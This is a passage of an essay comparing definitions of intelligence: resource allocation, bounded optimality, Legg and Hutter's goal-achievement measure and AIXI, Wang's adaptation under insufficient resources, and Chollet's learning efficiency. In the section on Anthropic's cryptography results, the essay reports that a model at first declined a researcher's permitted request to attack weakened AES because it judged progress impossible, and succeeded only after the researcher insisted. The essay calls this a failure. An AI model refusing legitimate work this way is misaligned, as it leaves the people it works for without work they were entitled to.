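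On average, players earned 0.92 points less per round than the best planner could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than a player clicking at random. About 81.5% of their clicks continued the route that looked best so far, compared with 51.7% of random clicks. A model of optimal planning best described 45 players, while a simpler rule of exploring the most promising route described 41 others better. The simple rule earned nearly as much as optimal planning, so good results in this game do not require sophisticated planning.

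People also changed their methods when the game changed. When the large gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, players who could click anywhere looked there first. They preferred to start at the beginning and work forwards when large values were equally likely everywhere, although this order had no advantage under the optimal model. The habit reduced their performance only slightly. Lieder and Griffiths report similar results from earlier planning research, in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, although their steps matched those of the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

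The game differs from ordinary planning because revealed values stay on the screen, so players do not need to remember them. A person planning a journey in their head is much more limited by memory and might do worse.

*Pause before action* (2025) extends the anchoring model to judging whether more than half the squares in a grid are black. It simulates 500 people who each make the judgement 1,000 times, adjusting a first guess in small steps. In the model, a short wait before answering leaves time for more adjustments. Because the simulated people follow the model by design, the simulations show what it implies, but only experiments with real people can test it.

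### Deciding how much to think about thinking

The driver who pulls over has already decided that the bridges are worth thinking about. If that decision also took thought, the driver should first have decided whether that thought was worthwhile, and so on without end. The economists John Conlisk and Barton Lipman, among others, have written about this regress. It is a particular problem for the allocation account, because an agent that had to work out how best to allocate its thinking before it could think would never start.

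*Economic Competence as a Scarce Resource* (Pelikan, 1988) describes a similar problem for whole societies. The ability to make good economic decisions is scarce, so a society has to allocate it, for example by putting competent people in charge of firms. But allocating it well takes the same ability. Pelikan argues that evolutionary theory offers the only known solution, because it can explain how competence develops without anyone competent in charge at the start. A market can remove incompetent managers through bankruptcy even if nobody can recognise them in advance.

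Lieder and Griffiths give the same kind of answer for individual minds. They believe that people never have to solve the equation for the best heuristic, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most of the decisions people face. Someone can follow the rule of taking the first acceptable gamble without calculating whether it is the best rule. Similarly, an animal can learn from experience how much planning tends to help in different situations, store those values, and use them to decide whether to plan. Looking up a stored value takes very little thought, so the regress stops there.

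This reply works, but a policy settled beforehand can become outdated. Gershman and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers train animals to work for food, then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained animals respond to the change, but animals with very long training keep working for the food out of habit. The habit saved thought while conditions stayed the same. Similarly, evolved rules work well only in the situations that evolution has prepared a species for.

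The reply also raises the question of whether a creature deserves credit for rules it inherited. If evolution has given an insect excellent rules for using its tiny brain, the insect allocates its computation well without ever deciding how to. A defender of the allocation account can call the insect intelligent in its usual surroundings, or can require an intelligent creature to find new rules when its surroundings change. The second option fits ordinary usage better, but it makes learning part of the definition.

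### Whether costs can explain any behaviour

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how resource-rational analysis includes the cost of thinking in an agent's utility function. A critic can object that a theorist who is free to choose this cost can make almost any behaviour optimal. Suppose that thinking about a problem for *t* minutes brings a benefit of 10√*t*, so the marginal return after *t* minutes is 5/√*t* per minute. If someone stops after four minutes, the theorist can make that decision optimal by setting the cost of thinking at 2.5 per minute. If they stop after 25 minutes instead, the theorist can do the same with a cost of 1 per minute.

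Pelikan discusses the economist Lawrence Boland's argument that any agent can be viewed as optimizing something under some constraints. Pelikan accepts that this can be a useful way to analyse behaviour, and points out that physicists describe a falling body as minimizing its potential energy. The comparison is a problem for defining intelligence as the allocation of scarce resources, because a theorist who may choose the goals and costs after watching what happens can describe a falling stone as allocating as well as a chess champion does.

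The best reply is to measure or fix the costs independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The bus experiment did this for time and error by charging for them, and the planning game did it partly by imposing a three-second wait. Researchers can also measure mental effort directly. Gershman and colleagues describe experiments in which people choose between tasks that differ in difficulty and reward, which shows how much reward they will give up to avoid effort. Researchers can then use this estimate to predict what the same people will do in another task.

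Some predictions have passed this kind of test. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that derived a previously unknown strategy for choosing among bets with hidden payoffs. A person using the strategy checks what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used it for the kinds of decision in which the analysis had shown it to be best.

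The planning research offers another example. The researchers found that players of the spider game preferred to plan forwards, and added this preference to their model. Additions made after seeing the results could make any theory fit, so the model needed testing on new data. The researchers then gave 93 new people a different task, planning a cheap road trip between cities, and the model with the preference predicted their behaviour better than the alternatives.

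Measuring how much time and computation a person or model uses does not always explain why they stop or continue. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people, who sometimes give up on a problem quickly, with AI models that keep reasoning. A person who gives up may expect little improvement from further thought, or may expect as much improvement as the model predicts but care less about the answer. The paper proposes randomly varying how much computation a model may use, to measure how much further thought improves its answers. This would not measure how much anyone values the answers, and behaviour alone may not reveal that either.

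### Rationality or intelligence

Lieder and Griffiths make the most modest claim, calling resource rationality "a methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Gershman and colleagues go further and describe a "view of intelligence as computational rationality". But they say only that intelligence "sometimes" lies mostly in knowing how to allocate scarce resources for thinking, and their view also includes forming beliefs and planning actions.

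Russell comes closest to a definition. He and Subramanian proposed that AI could usefully be described as the study of bounded optimality, though they added that this claim might not stand the test of time. Russell has also offered bounded optimality as a candidate definition of intelligence. In *Defining Intelligence*, an essay on the website Edge, he explains bounded optimality as the best possible program for a machine that "doesn't run infinitely fast".

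Bounded optimality is awkward as a definition of intelligence because it measures how well a program uses a particular machine, and so does not rank different machines by intelligence. A pocket calculator that runs the best program it can hold is bounded-optimal, while a powerful chess computer with one small flaw in its program is not, even though most people would call the chess computer more intelligent.

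A defender could rank systems by *V*, the expected utility each achieves in the same environments. The chess computer would then beat the calculator at chess, as it should. But a faster machine running a wasteful program could also beat a slower machine running the best program it can hold, so the ranking would measure results instead of good allocation.

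## The view that intelligence is achieving goals, whatever the cost

Judging systems by their results, regardless of waste, is a problem for the allocation account but the central idea of the goal-achievement account. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed its best-known version. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) compares psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, such as the capacity to learn from experience or to adapt to new situations. All of them describe someone dealing with an environment. Success there requires a goal, and people need to learn only when they don't fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

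### How the measure works

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this sentence into a formula that applies to any agent, from a fly to a computer program. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward can be for any task, just as a dog can learn many different tricks for treats.

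In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, the best guess is two, and an agent that keeps count of the results can discover this.

Which agent does best can depend on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second takes the lead after 640 turns. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick one time horizon for every case, so they limited the total reward in each environment to 1. Rewards in an environment that never ends must eventually shrink, and how fast they shrink determines whether the agent that explores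 longer ends up with more total reward.

An agent's score is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

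Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so people already score higher on these tests by preferring simple patterns.

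Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A chess computer that earns all the reward in the 10-bit environment and none elsewhere would score about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the 2-bit and 3-bit environments and none in the 10-bit one would score about 0.19. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, which played chess at world-champion level, below a basic program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats them.

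Critics have objected to this weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the few below that level almost completely determines its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. These objections concern how to add up results from different environments, so someone who accepted them could still define intelligence by results.

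### An agent with nothing to economise on in its head

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world, at first giving simpler ones higher probability, and revises the probabilities after each observation. It then considers every course of action and everything that might follow, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

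AIXI can still be unlucky. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it sometimes fails.

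AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide when to stop thinking. It can follow every line of play and consider every timetable before it acts, whereas a real chess program has to abandon unpromising lines, and the driver near the drawbridges had to decide whether remembering the timetable was worth two minutes. Wang's definition of intelligence, which Chen quotes, requires insufficient knowledge and resources, so AIXI would not be intelligent under it.

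No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, nevertheless treats AIXI as the upper end of a continuous scale of machine intelligence. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computation, although the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily.

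The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, and Hutter and Jan Leike examined the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of initial probabilities can prevent even AIXI, which has unlimited computation, from ever settling on the best actions, though adding a good method of exploration can reduce the problem.

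### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter knew of Kurzweil's and Wang's definitions, but thought that mentioning limited resources in a definition was "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every intelligent system is subject to them, and a definition doesn't need to say so. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a new kind of computing vastly more powerful than today's, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

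They add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They still consider efficiency important, and say a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. This goal makes sense only if intelligence is different from efficiency, since otherwise the goal would be the most efficiency per unit of computation.

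The rat is a good argument against dividing results by resources. A defender of the allocation account can reply that each of the rat's brain cells might do more work, as a better fireplace gets more heat from the same log. Robbins would call this technique, and the rat and the human could still be equally good at allocation. But an ordinary rat raises the same problem as the pocket calculator, because if it used its small brain perfectly, it would rank above a slightly wasteful person.

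The claim that limits are superfluous is less convincing for the formula. In the real world, an agent that thinks too slowly fails to achieve its goals, so the informal definition already penalises it. In the formula, the agent and environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Kurzweil's large cat would stay on its branch even if its prey thought for a thousand years. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs so much computation that it would never act in practice. If limits on computation are part of reality, the formula omits a part that affects whether agents succeed.

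### One life and one body

Unlimited computation removes only one kind of scarcity, because AIXI can still take only one action per turn and cannot redo a turn. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two turns, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. The 0.05 is the opportunity cost of climbing and sliding, even for an agent that can compare the options instantly.

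A doctor who could think infinitely fast would likewise have only one body, so could not treat patients in Leeds and Cardiff at once. In the game with the banknotes, the player has one life to risk. Genewein and colleagues list similar limits for machines far more intelligent than people. Some experiments on living things or economies can't be simulated accurately enough, so they have to run at their natural speed, and building anything takes time, energy and materials.

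Even a mind with unlimited computation therefore has something to allocate. But this does not show that intelligence is the allocation of scarce resources, because AIXI handles all these trade-offs by choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter can say that good allocation is one of the things an agent must do to achieve goals when resources are scarce, and that it already raises the agent's score on their measure.

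The measure also includes environments where the difficulty is in learning how the world works, not in balancing competing ends. In the simplest one that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. An agent that knows this will always send 1, and gives up nothing of value by doing so. If it keeps sending 0, it has failed to learn the rule.

Computing takes time and electricity that a real machine could use for other purposes, so scarcity of computation is connected to scarcity in the world. The theory of AIXI leaves out this connection. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any of the computable worlds it considers. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes a more realistic framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, called space-time-embedded intelligence,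 which drops the assumptions of perfect memory and huge amounts of computation. An agent that is part of its world has less time to act if it spends longer thinking.

### A giant table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length, and answers by looking up the right one. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Block thought the machine was plainly unintelligent, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

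Legg and Hutter accept that the argument applies to their measure, as it does to any test of outward behaviour. They reply that if such a table did well in a wide range of environments, it would be intelligent by definition. They "simply do not care" whether it did so cleverly or with absurd inefficiency.

A table with a reply for every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would be extremely inefficient. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that it would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Each additional word of conversation would multiply that number by 10,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), observes that such a table would be finite but far too large for the observed universe. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) summarises his view that if a compact program conversed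 equally well, the best explanation of its compactness would be that it could learn, reason and form abstract representations.

This seems to favour the allocation account, because the table wastes an enormous amount of memory, which could explain why it looks unintelligent. But this depends on which resource one counts. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) notes that looking up an answer takes the same amount of computing time however large the table is. If one counts only time, the table would be extremely efficient at conversation.

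*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts storage instead. It scores a table by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of questions the table can answer, then dividing by the number of bits the table stores. A table with eight one-bit answers scores 3/8. One with 1,024 such answers scores about 0.01, although it can answer 128 times as many questions. Block's table scores almost zero. The score measures how compactly a system stores its answers, not how it divides storage among competing ends.

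Block's objection would also hold if memory were free, because the table would waste nothing of value but would still be retrieving replies that somebody else had composed. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, so nobody needs to examine its internal processes. Neither account attributes the table's lack of intelligence to waste. Waste has a different role in Aaronson's argument, which is that when memory is limited, a system that converses well must be doing something better than looking up answers.

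### What 60 hours and $100,000 bought

The same question arises in practice when an AI model makes an expensive discovery. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to prove that it is communicating with the right party, and a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in charges for using the model.

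The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For a small version of the scheme, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this version was a test challenge, not one of the two designed to meet official security levels. Versions with larger keys remain impractical to attack, according to Anthropic.

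Suppose the same discovery had cost $1 million. On the goal-achievement account, the model would have shown just as much intelligence, while dividing results by cost would make it a tenth as intelligent. Neither answer seems right in every case, because it matters why the cost was higher. The model's reasoning would have been the same if Anthropic had charged ten times as much for computation. But if the model had pursued ten times as many hopeless ideas, it would have shown worse judgment about which ideas were promising.

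The actual search included a mistake of this kind. One of several copies of the model working together dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. If both had dismissed it, the search might have gone on for much longer. The bill is useful evidence about how well a system searches, but it would add little about the model's intelligence for someone who could read a full record of the search.

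Resources also affect what the discovery shows about people. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptography researcher, describes the attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools, without fundamentally new mathematics. It adds that too few people have studied the hard problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks remain. Human experts may have missed the attack because they had too little time for HAWK. If so, part of the difference is in resources, as in the argument from wealth.

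Anthropic's second result illustrates the difference between being able to solve a problem and judging that it is worth trying. A researcher asked the model to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption standard. At first the model would not try, because it considered progress impossible. This was a reasonable guess, since AES is one of the most thoroughly studied encryption methods in the world. After the researcher insisted, the model found an attack on one of the weakened versions that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

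The model's initial refusal was a failure on both accounts. It misallocated effort, and it would have lowered the model's score on a measure of results, because an agent that doesn't try achieves nothing. The accounts differ on whether the later discovery shows that the model was intelligent all along or that it needed someone else to allocate its effort.

### Measures that count time

Legg and Hutter consider speed in their recent work with Genewein and colleagues. They describe artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and add that it would also work faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Legg and Hutter's original formula cannot account for this difference.

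Schaul and colleagues compare two ways of counting an agent's thinking time. The first gives the agent unlimited time and adjusts its reward for the time it uses. They consider this seriously flawed, because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting randomly and very fast. Suppose a careful player takes ten seconds to play a game and earns 0.9, while a random player takes a hundredth of a second and earns 0.05. The careful player earns 0.09 per second and the random player 5.

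Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget and measure the reward it achieves within it. The agent first practises without being scored, then chooses when to start the evaluation, after which it cannot return to practising. Its score is its average reward per completed game, so playing many games badly doesn't help. An agent that starts too early may not have learned enough, while one that practises until time runs out scores zero. Schaul and colleagues would also prefer games that continue while the agent is thinking, instead of waiting for it as they do in the formula.

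In 2010, the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test, which can stop at any moment and still give an estimate that becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Schaul and colleagues obtain this property by drawing environments at random, with simpler ones more likely, and averaging the agent's results.

Another approach counts the time needed to run the environment. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. A related measure of complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing *K* with one of these so that researchers could build a practical test. This would not change their view of resources, because neither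 method penalises an agent for thinking slowly.

A fixed budget does penalise slow agents, but whoever sets it has to specify how time is measured. If the budget is ten minutes, installing a faster chip can raise a program's score. Schaul and colleagues recommend units that depend as little as possible on the hardware, such as the number of instructions the processor carries out. A program would then get the same score on either chip if the game waited for its moves, but the faster chip would still help in a game that continues in real time.

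## The views that intelligence is adaptation or efficient learning

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang calls a system intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings even though it has too little knowledge, time and memory for the problems it faces. This shortage lasts as long as the system exists, whereas a fixed budget constrains an agent only during a test. In the same year, François Chollet, another AI researcher, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Scarcity matters in both definitions, but both make learning the essence of intelligence, while the allocation account makes it the division of scarce resources.

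### A system that never has enough

Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to new tasks. A nurse alone on a hospital ward at night works under these conditions. The nurse can remember only so much and see one patient at a time. Patients call whenever they need something, and late help may be useless. A patient may have a symptom the nurse has never seen, or one that contradicts what the nurse has learned, and the nurse still has to respond.

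Most software is in an easier position because its resources, though limited, are sufficient for everything it attempts, as Wang explains in a chapter of an online book, *Intelligence under restriction*. When a disk is too full to save a file, the user has to decide what to delete. A program that needs three seconds to solve a problem gives no answer to a user who can wait only two, and no better answer to one who waits seven.

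The difference between limited and insufficient resources helps to answer Legg and Hutter, who thought that mentioning resource limits in a definition was either superfluous or wrong. Every computer has limited resources, so requiring limited resources would exclude nothing. Wang requires insufficient resources, which excludes a pocket calculator because it can do the sums people type into it and does nothing harder. Wang also argues that the condition isn't wrong, because all the intelligence tests he knows of have a stated or implied time limit, and people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility. He also denies that a limited system must become more like AIXI as it gains resources.

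Wang's view implies that a system no longer needs intelligence to solve a problem once it has enough knowledge and time for it, because it can then follow a known procedure. Wang accepts this consequence, though many people would find it odd, and thinks it is why people stop calling a task AI soon after computers master it.

### Adapting without finding the best answer

Bounded optimality sets a standard for good allocation, which is the program with the highest expected utility given a probability for each environment. Wang's system has no such standard. It is open to any future, so nobody can guarantee that its experience will predict what comes next, even probabilistically. It also has to ignore some possibilities known to be relevant, because it has no time to consider them.

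For this reason Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. If a farmer sows according to twenty years of rainfall and then loses the crop in an unprecedented drought, the farmer has still adapted, because the choice was right given the farmer's experience. A defender of the allocation account could judge the farmer the same way, by what the farmer knew when sowing.

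They differ more over creatures whose abilities don't change. Wang regards an invariable ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in machines. He adds that instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. An insect with excellent inherited rules for dividing its day might therefore allocate its time better than an animal that spends hours experimenting. Wang would call only the experimenting animal intelligent, but on the allocation account the insect would be the more intelligent of the two, at least until its surroundings changed.

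Wang also thinks that Simon and Russell did not go far enough. A system with bounded resources can manage if it accepts only tasks within its range, but the nurse can't send away every patient with an unfamiliar complaint. Russell's theory selects the best program from a given set, while Wang's own AI system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), has to build a new procedure for each problem from small steps of inference.

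Allocation is still important in NARS. The system works on many tasks at once and cannot finish them all, so it divides its time and memory according to priorities derived from experience. Wang says that attention and forgetting both result from this. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) even states that for the part of NARS that controls its reasoning, being more intelligent means using resources more efficiently. This is a substantial concession to the allocation account, but he adds that two versions of NARS may divide their resources differently, do well at different tasks and still be about equally intelligent. He compares such differences to personality. He also thinks a version would be more intelligent if it could express more ideas or draw more kinds of inference, and neither of these is a way of using resources more efficiently.

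### Experts, geniuses and sand in a bucket

If intelligence requires insufficient resources, someone who learns enough to escape the shortage would seem to become less intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, raise this objection with the "Resilient Expert", a system that has used many resources to acquire knowledge and now has several ways to solve any problem it meets. Their example is a honeybee, which rarely lacks the means to navigate because it can use landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a record of its own speed and direction.

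Wang can reply that evolution allocated most of the bee's resources, so its navigation may be instinct. He had also specified that a system's knowledge and resources must be insufficient for its overall situation, not for every task, and an expert navigator lacks knowledge in other areas. Crosby and Shevlin answer that an expert with ample knowledge in every domain is imaginable and would surely still be intelligent. The allocation account handles this case more easily than Wang's does, because it can attribute the expert's intelligence to having allocated resources well.

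Their other example is harder for both accounts to handle. A "Fragile Genius" might compose dazzling symphonies but be unable to obtain food, clothes or even manuscript paper without help. The composer adapts badly to shortage and also allocates resources badly, unless music is all that matters to them. Crosby and Shevlin conclude that a definition of intelligence should give some weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can do.

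The computer scientist Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers Wang's definition the most important proposed to date but thinks "adaptation" is too loose, because sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt through evolution. He would require "discretionarily constrained" adaptation, meaning that the system can work within any limits that it or somebody else chooses to add. One can ask a person to wash the dishes without breaking them, or to finish before noon, but one cannot instruct evolution this way. People also set their own constraints, as when a teacher decides to mark all the assignments in the morning to free the afternoon for writing.

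Thórisson's own example involves allocation too, since the teacher divides a day between two goals. But before dividing the day this way, the teacher had to think of finishing by noon as a way to make the goals compatible.

Wang's longer explanation already excludes sand and evolution, because it requires an information-processing system that changes within its lifetime through its own experience. The short definition does not make this clear. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand the short definition. It therefore does poorly on Carnap's criterion of exactness, as the allocation account does.

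### Chollet's formula

Wang's 2022 paper describes a system's skill as a curve over time and identifies intelligence with the curve's slope. An ordinary program has a flat curve. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, while NARS is supposed to keep improving. Among people, who start with similar abilities, those with more skill at a given age have usually learned faster. This doesn't hold for computers, because a programmer can build in the skill from the start.

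Chollet builds the same thought into a measure. Unlimited built-in knowledge or training data would let developers "buy" skill, in the words of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks. It still uses Chollet's definition, and describes AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Leaving aside the weights for different tasks and the averages over tasks and courses of training, a system's score is

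generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

Built-in knowledge and experience count only so far as they are relevant to the task, as a share of the information that a good solution contains. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training leaves the system to work out. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives this term as

GD = *H*(Sol | TrainSol) / *H*(Sol).

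Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. *H*(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol, and *H*(Sol | TrainSol) is that length when TrainSol is available as a starting point. GD is 1 if the training solution doesn't help, and close to 0 if it also works in the test, in which case the system earns almost no credit.

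Suppose, with invented numbers, that three programs learn a card game and end up playing equally well.

| Program | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Programmed expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because it had to repeat some lessons it failed to absorb the first time. It has the same skill as the quick learner but a quarter of the score. The expert needed the least experience of the three, but it scores half as much as the quick learner because its programmers had already supplied most of the solution.

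Chollet's formula does not include computation, time, energy or money. Suppose the quick learner studied 30 games for 900 hours, and the slow learner studied 180 games for 10 hours. If each game and each hour of computing costs $1, training the quick learner costs $930 and training the slow learner costs $190. A buyer with a tight budget would prefer the slow learner, although it ranks far lower on Chollet's measure. Gurevich, a computer scientist, writes that efficient learning can mean, among other things, using less computation, but using less would not change the score.

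The formula also takes the task as given. Gurevich describes the training as a carefully crafted sequence of tasks, so the learner doesn't have to decide whether card games are worth learning, or how much time to take from something else to learn them. In Robbins's terms, Chollet's measure covers technique but not economy.

Gurevich's main technical objection is that the value of GD depends on the programming language. Suppose the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits in one language, which makes GD 0.01. In another language, every program might be a million bits longer. GD would then be 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task would go from very easy to almost as difficult as possible. Agreeing on one language would remove the ambiguity, but no program can calculate *H* or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich thinks the mathematics is best treated as inspiration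 and that Chollet's approach does not depend on it.

He is less sure that efficient learning is the whole of intelligence, though he calls it a manifestation of intelligence. He asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, and Valiant replied that he did not know which phenomenon it was meant to describe. One could also ask which phenomenon the allocation account is meant to describe.

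### Objections to learning efficiency

Chen argues that if intelligence were learning efficiency, people would become less intelligent as they grew up, because many studies find that children learn better than adults. When adults have an advantage in learning something new, it often comes from knowing related things, and Chollet's formula deliberately discounts built-in and earlier knowledge. It is therefore hard to explain with Chollet's definition why an experienced judge seems more intelligent than a bright ten-year-old. An allocation theorist could say that the judge knows which questions deserve attention.

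Chen also objects that AI systems can learn hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, so the definition would rank them far above people. This confuses speed with the efficiency that Chollet measures. Chollet's formula has experience in the denominator, so each additional piece of relevant data that a system needs lowers its score, however quickly the system learns it. For the same reason, Chen is mistaken in saying that the definition assumes unlimited data.

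A third difficulty is that "learning" covers different activities. According to Chen, most AI systems learn from prepared data during a separate training phase, while people keep learning from their surroundings, often without correct answers to learn from. A test based on labelled examples and one based on free exploration could rank the same two learners differently.

Chen's best objection is that learning curves can cross. Suppose Ana reaches 90% of full marks in Spanish after 100 hours of study and 99% after 1,000, while Ben needs 200 hours for 90% but only 500 for 99%. Chollet's formula requires a threshold of skill. Ana is the more efficient learner if the threshold is 90%, but Ben is if it is 99%, so the ranking depends on a number that the definition doesn't supply. The allocation account at least gives a basis for choosing the threshold, which is what the learner needs the skill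 for. Ana's way of learning suits someone going on holiday, while Ben's suits a future interpreter.

### Structure that is useful

Ana and Ben may still speak Spanish after they stop studying it. A definition based only on the rate of learning doesn't count this ability as intelligence, which is one problem that *Intelligence as Useful Structure* tries to solve. Besides limited resources, its definition requires internal structure that is useful to the system. This excludes crystals and hurricanes, which use energy from their surroundings to create order that doesn't help them act.

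The paper distinguishes three quantities. Adaptive reach is the average chance that a system succeeds across many environments. Useful structure is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's internal state carries about future conditions relevant to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations contain. Acquisition efficiency is the useful structure gained, divided by the energy dissipated in gaining it. A trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it keeps its useful structure and may have high adaptive reach.

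In the paper's simplest example, one hidden bit determines which of two actions keeps an agent safe, and a second bit is irrelevant. Three agents see both bits in eight rounds of training. Energy is measured in units of the minimum that physics allows for erasing one bit.

| Agent | What it stores | Useful bits | Energy used | Useful bits per unit of energy | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
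| Rule learner | Relevant bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Table of every case | Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | Irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The rule learner and the table both make perfect choices in training, but their results differ in 1,000 simulated environments with one to four irrelevant bits, where the table often fails. The difference in energy is less informative because it follows from an assumption that the table needs three erasures in each round and the rule learner needs two. The paper also leaves open how to measure useful structure in a brain or a large AI system.

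Limited resources have a more definite role here than in Wang's definition, since energy appears in a formula. Yet the paper keeps efficiency separate from capability rather than combining them into one score. It also allows useful structure to come from evolution, so the insect whose rules Wang dismisses as instinct could count as intelligent.

### Is learning a kind of investment?

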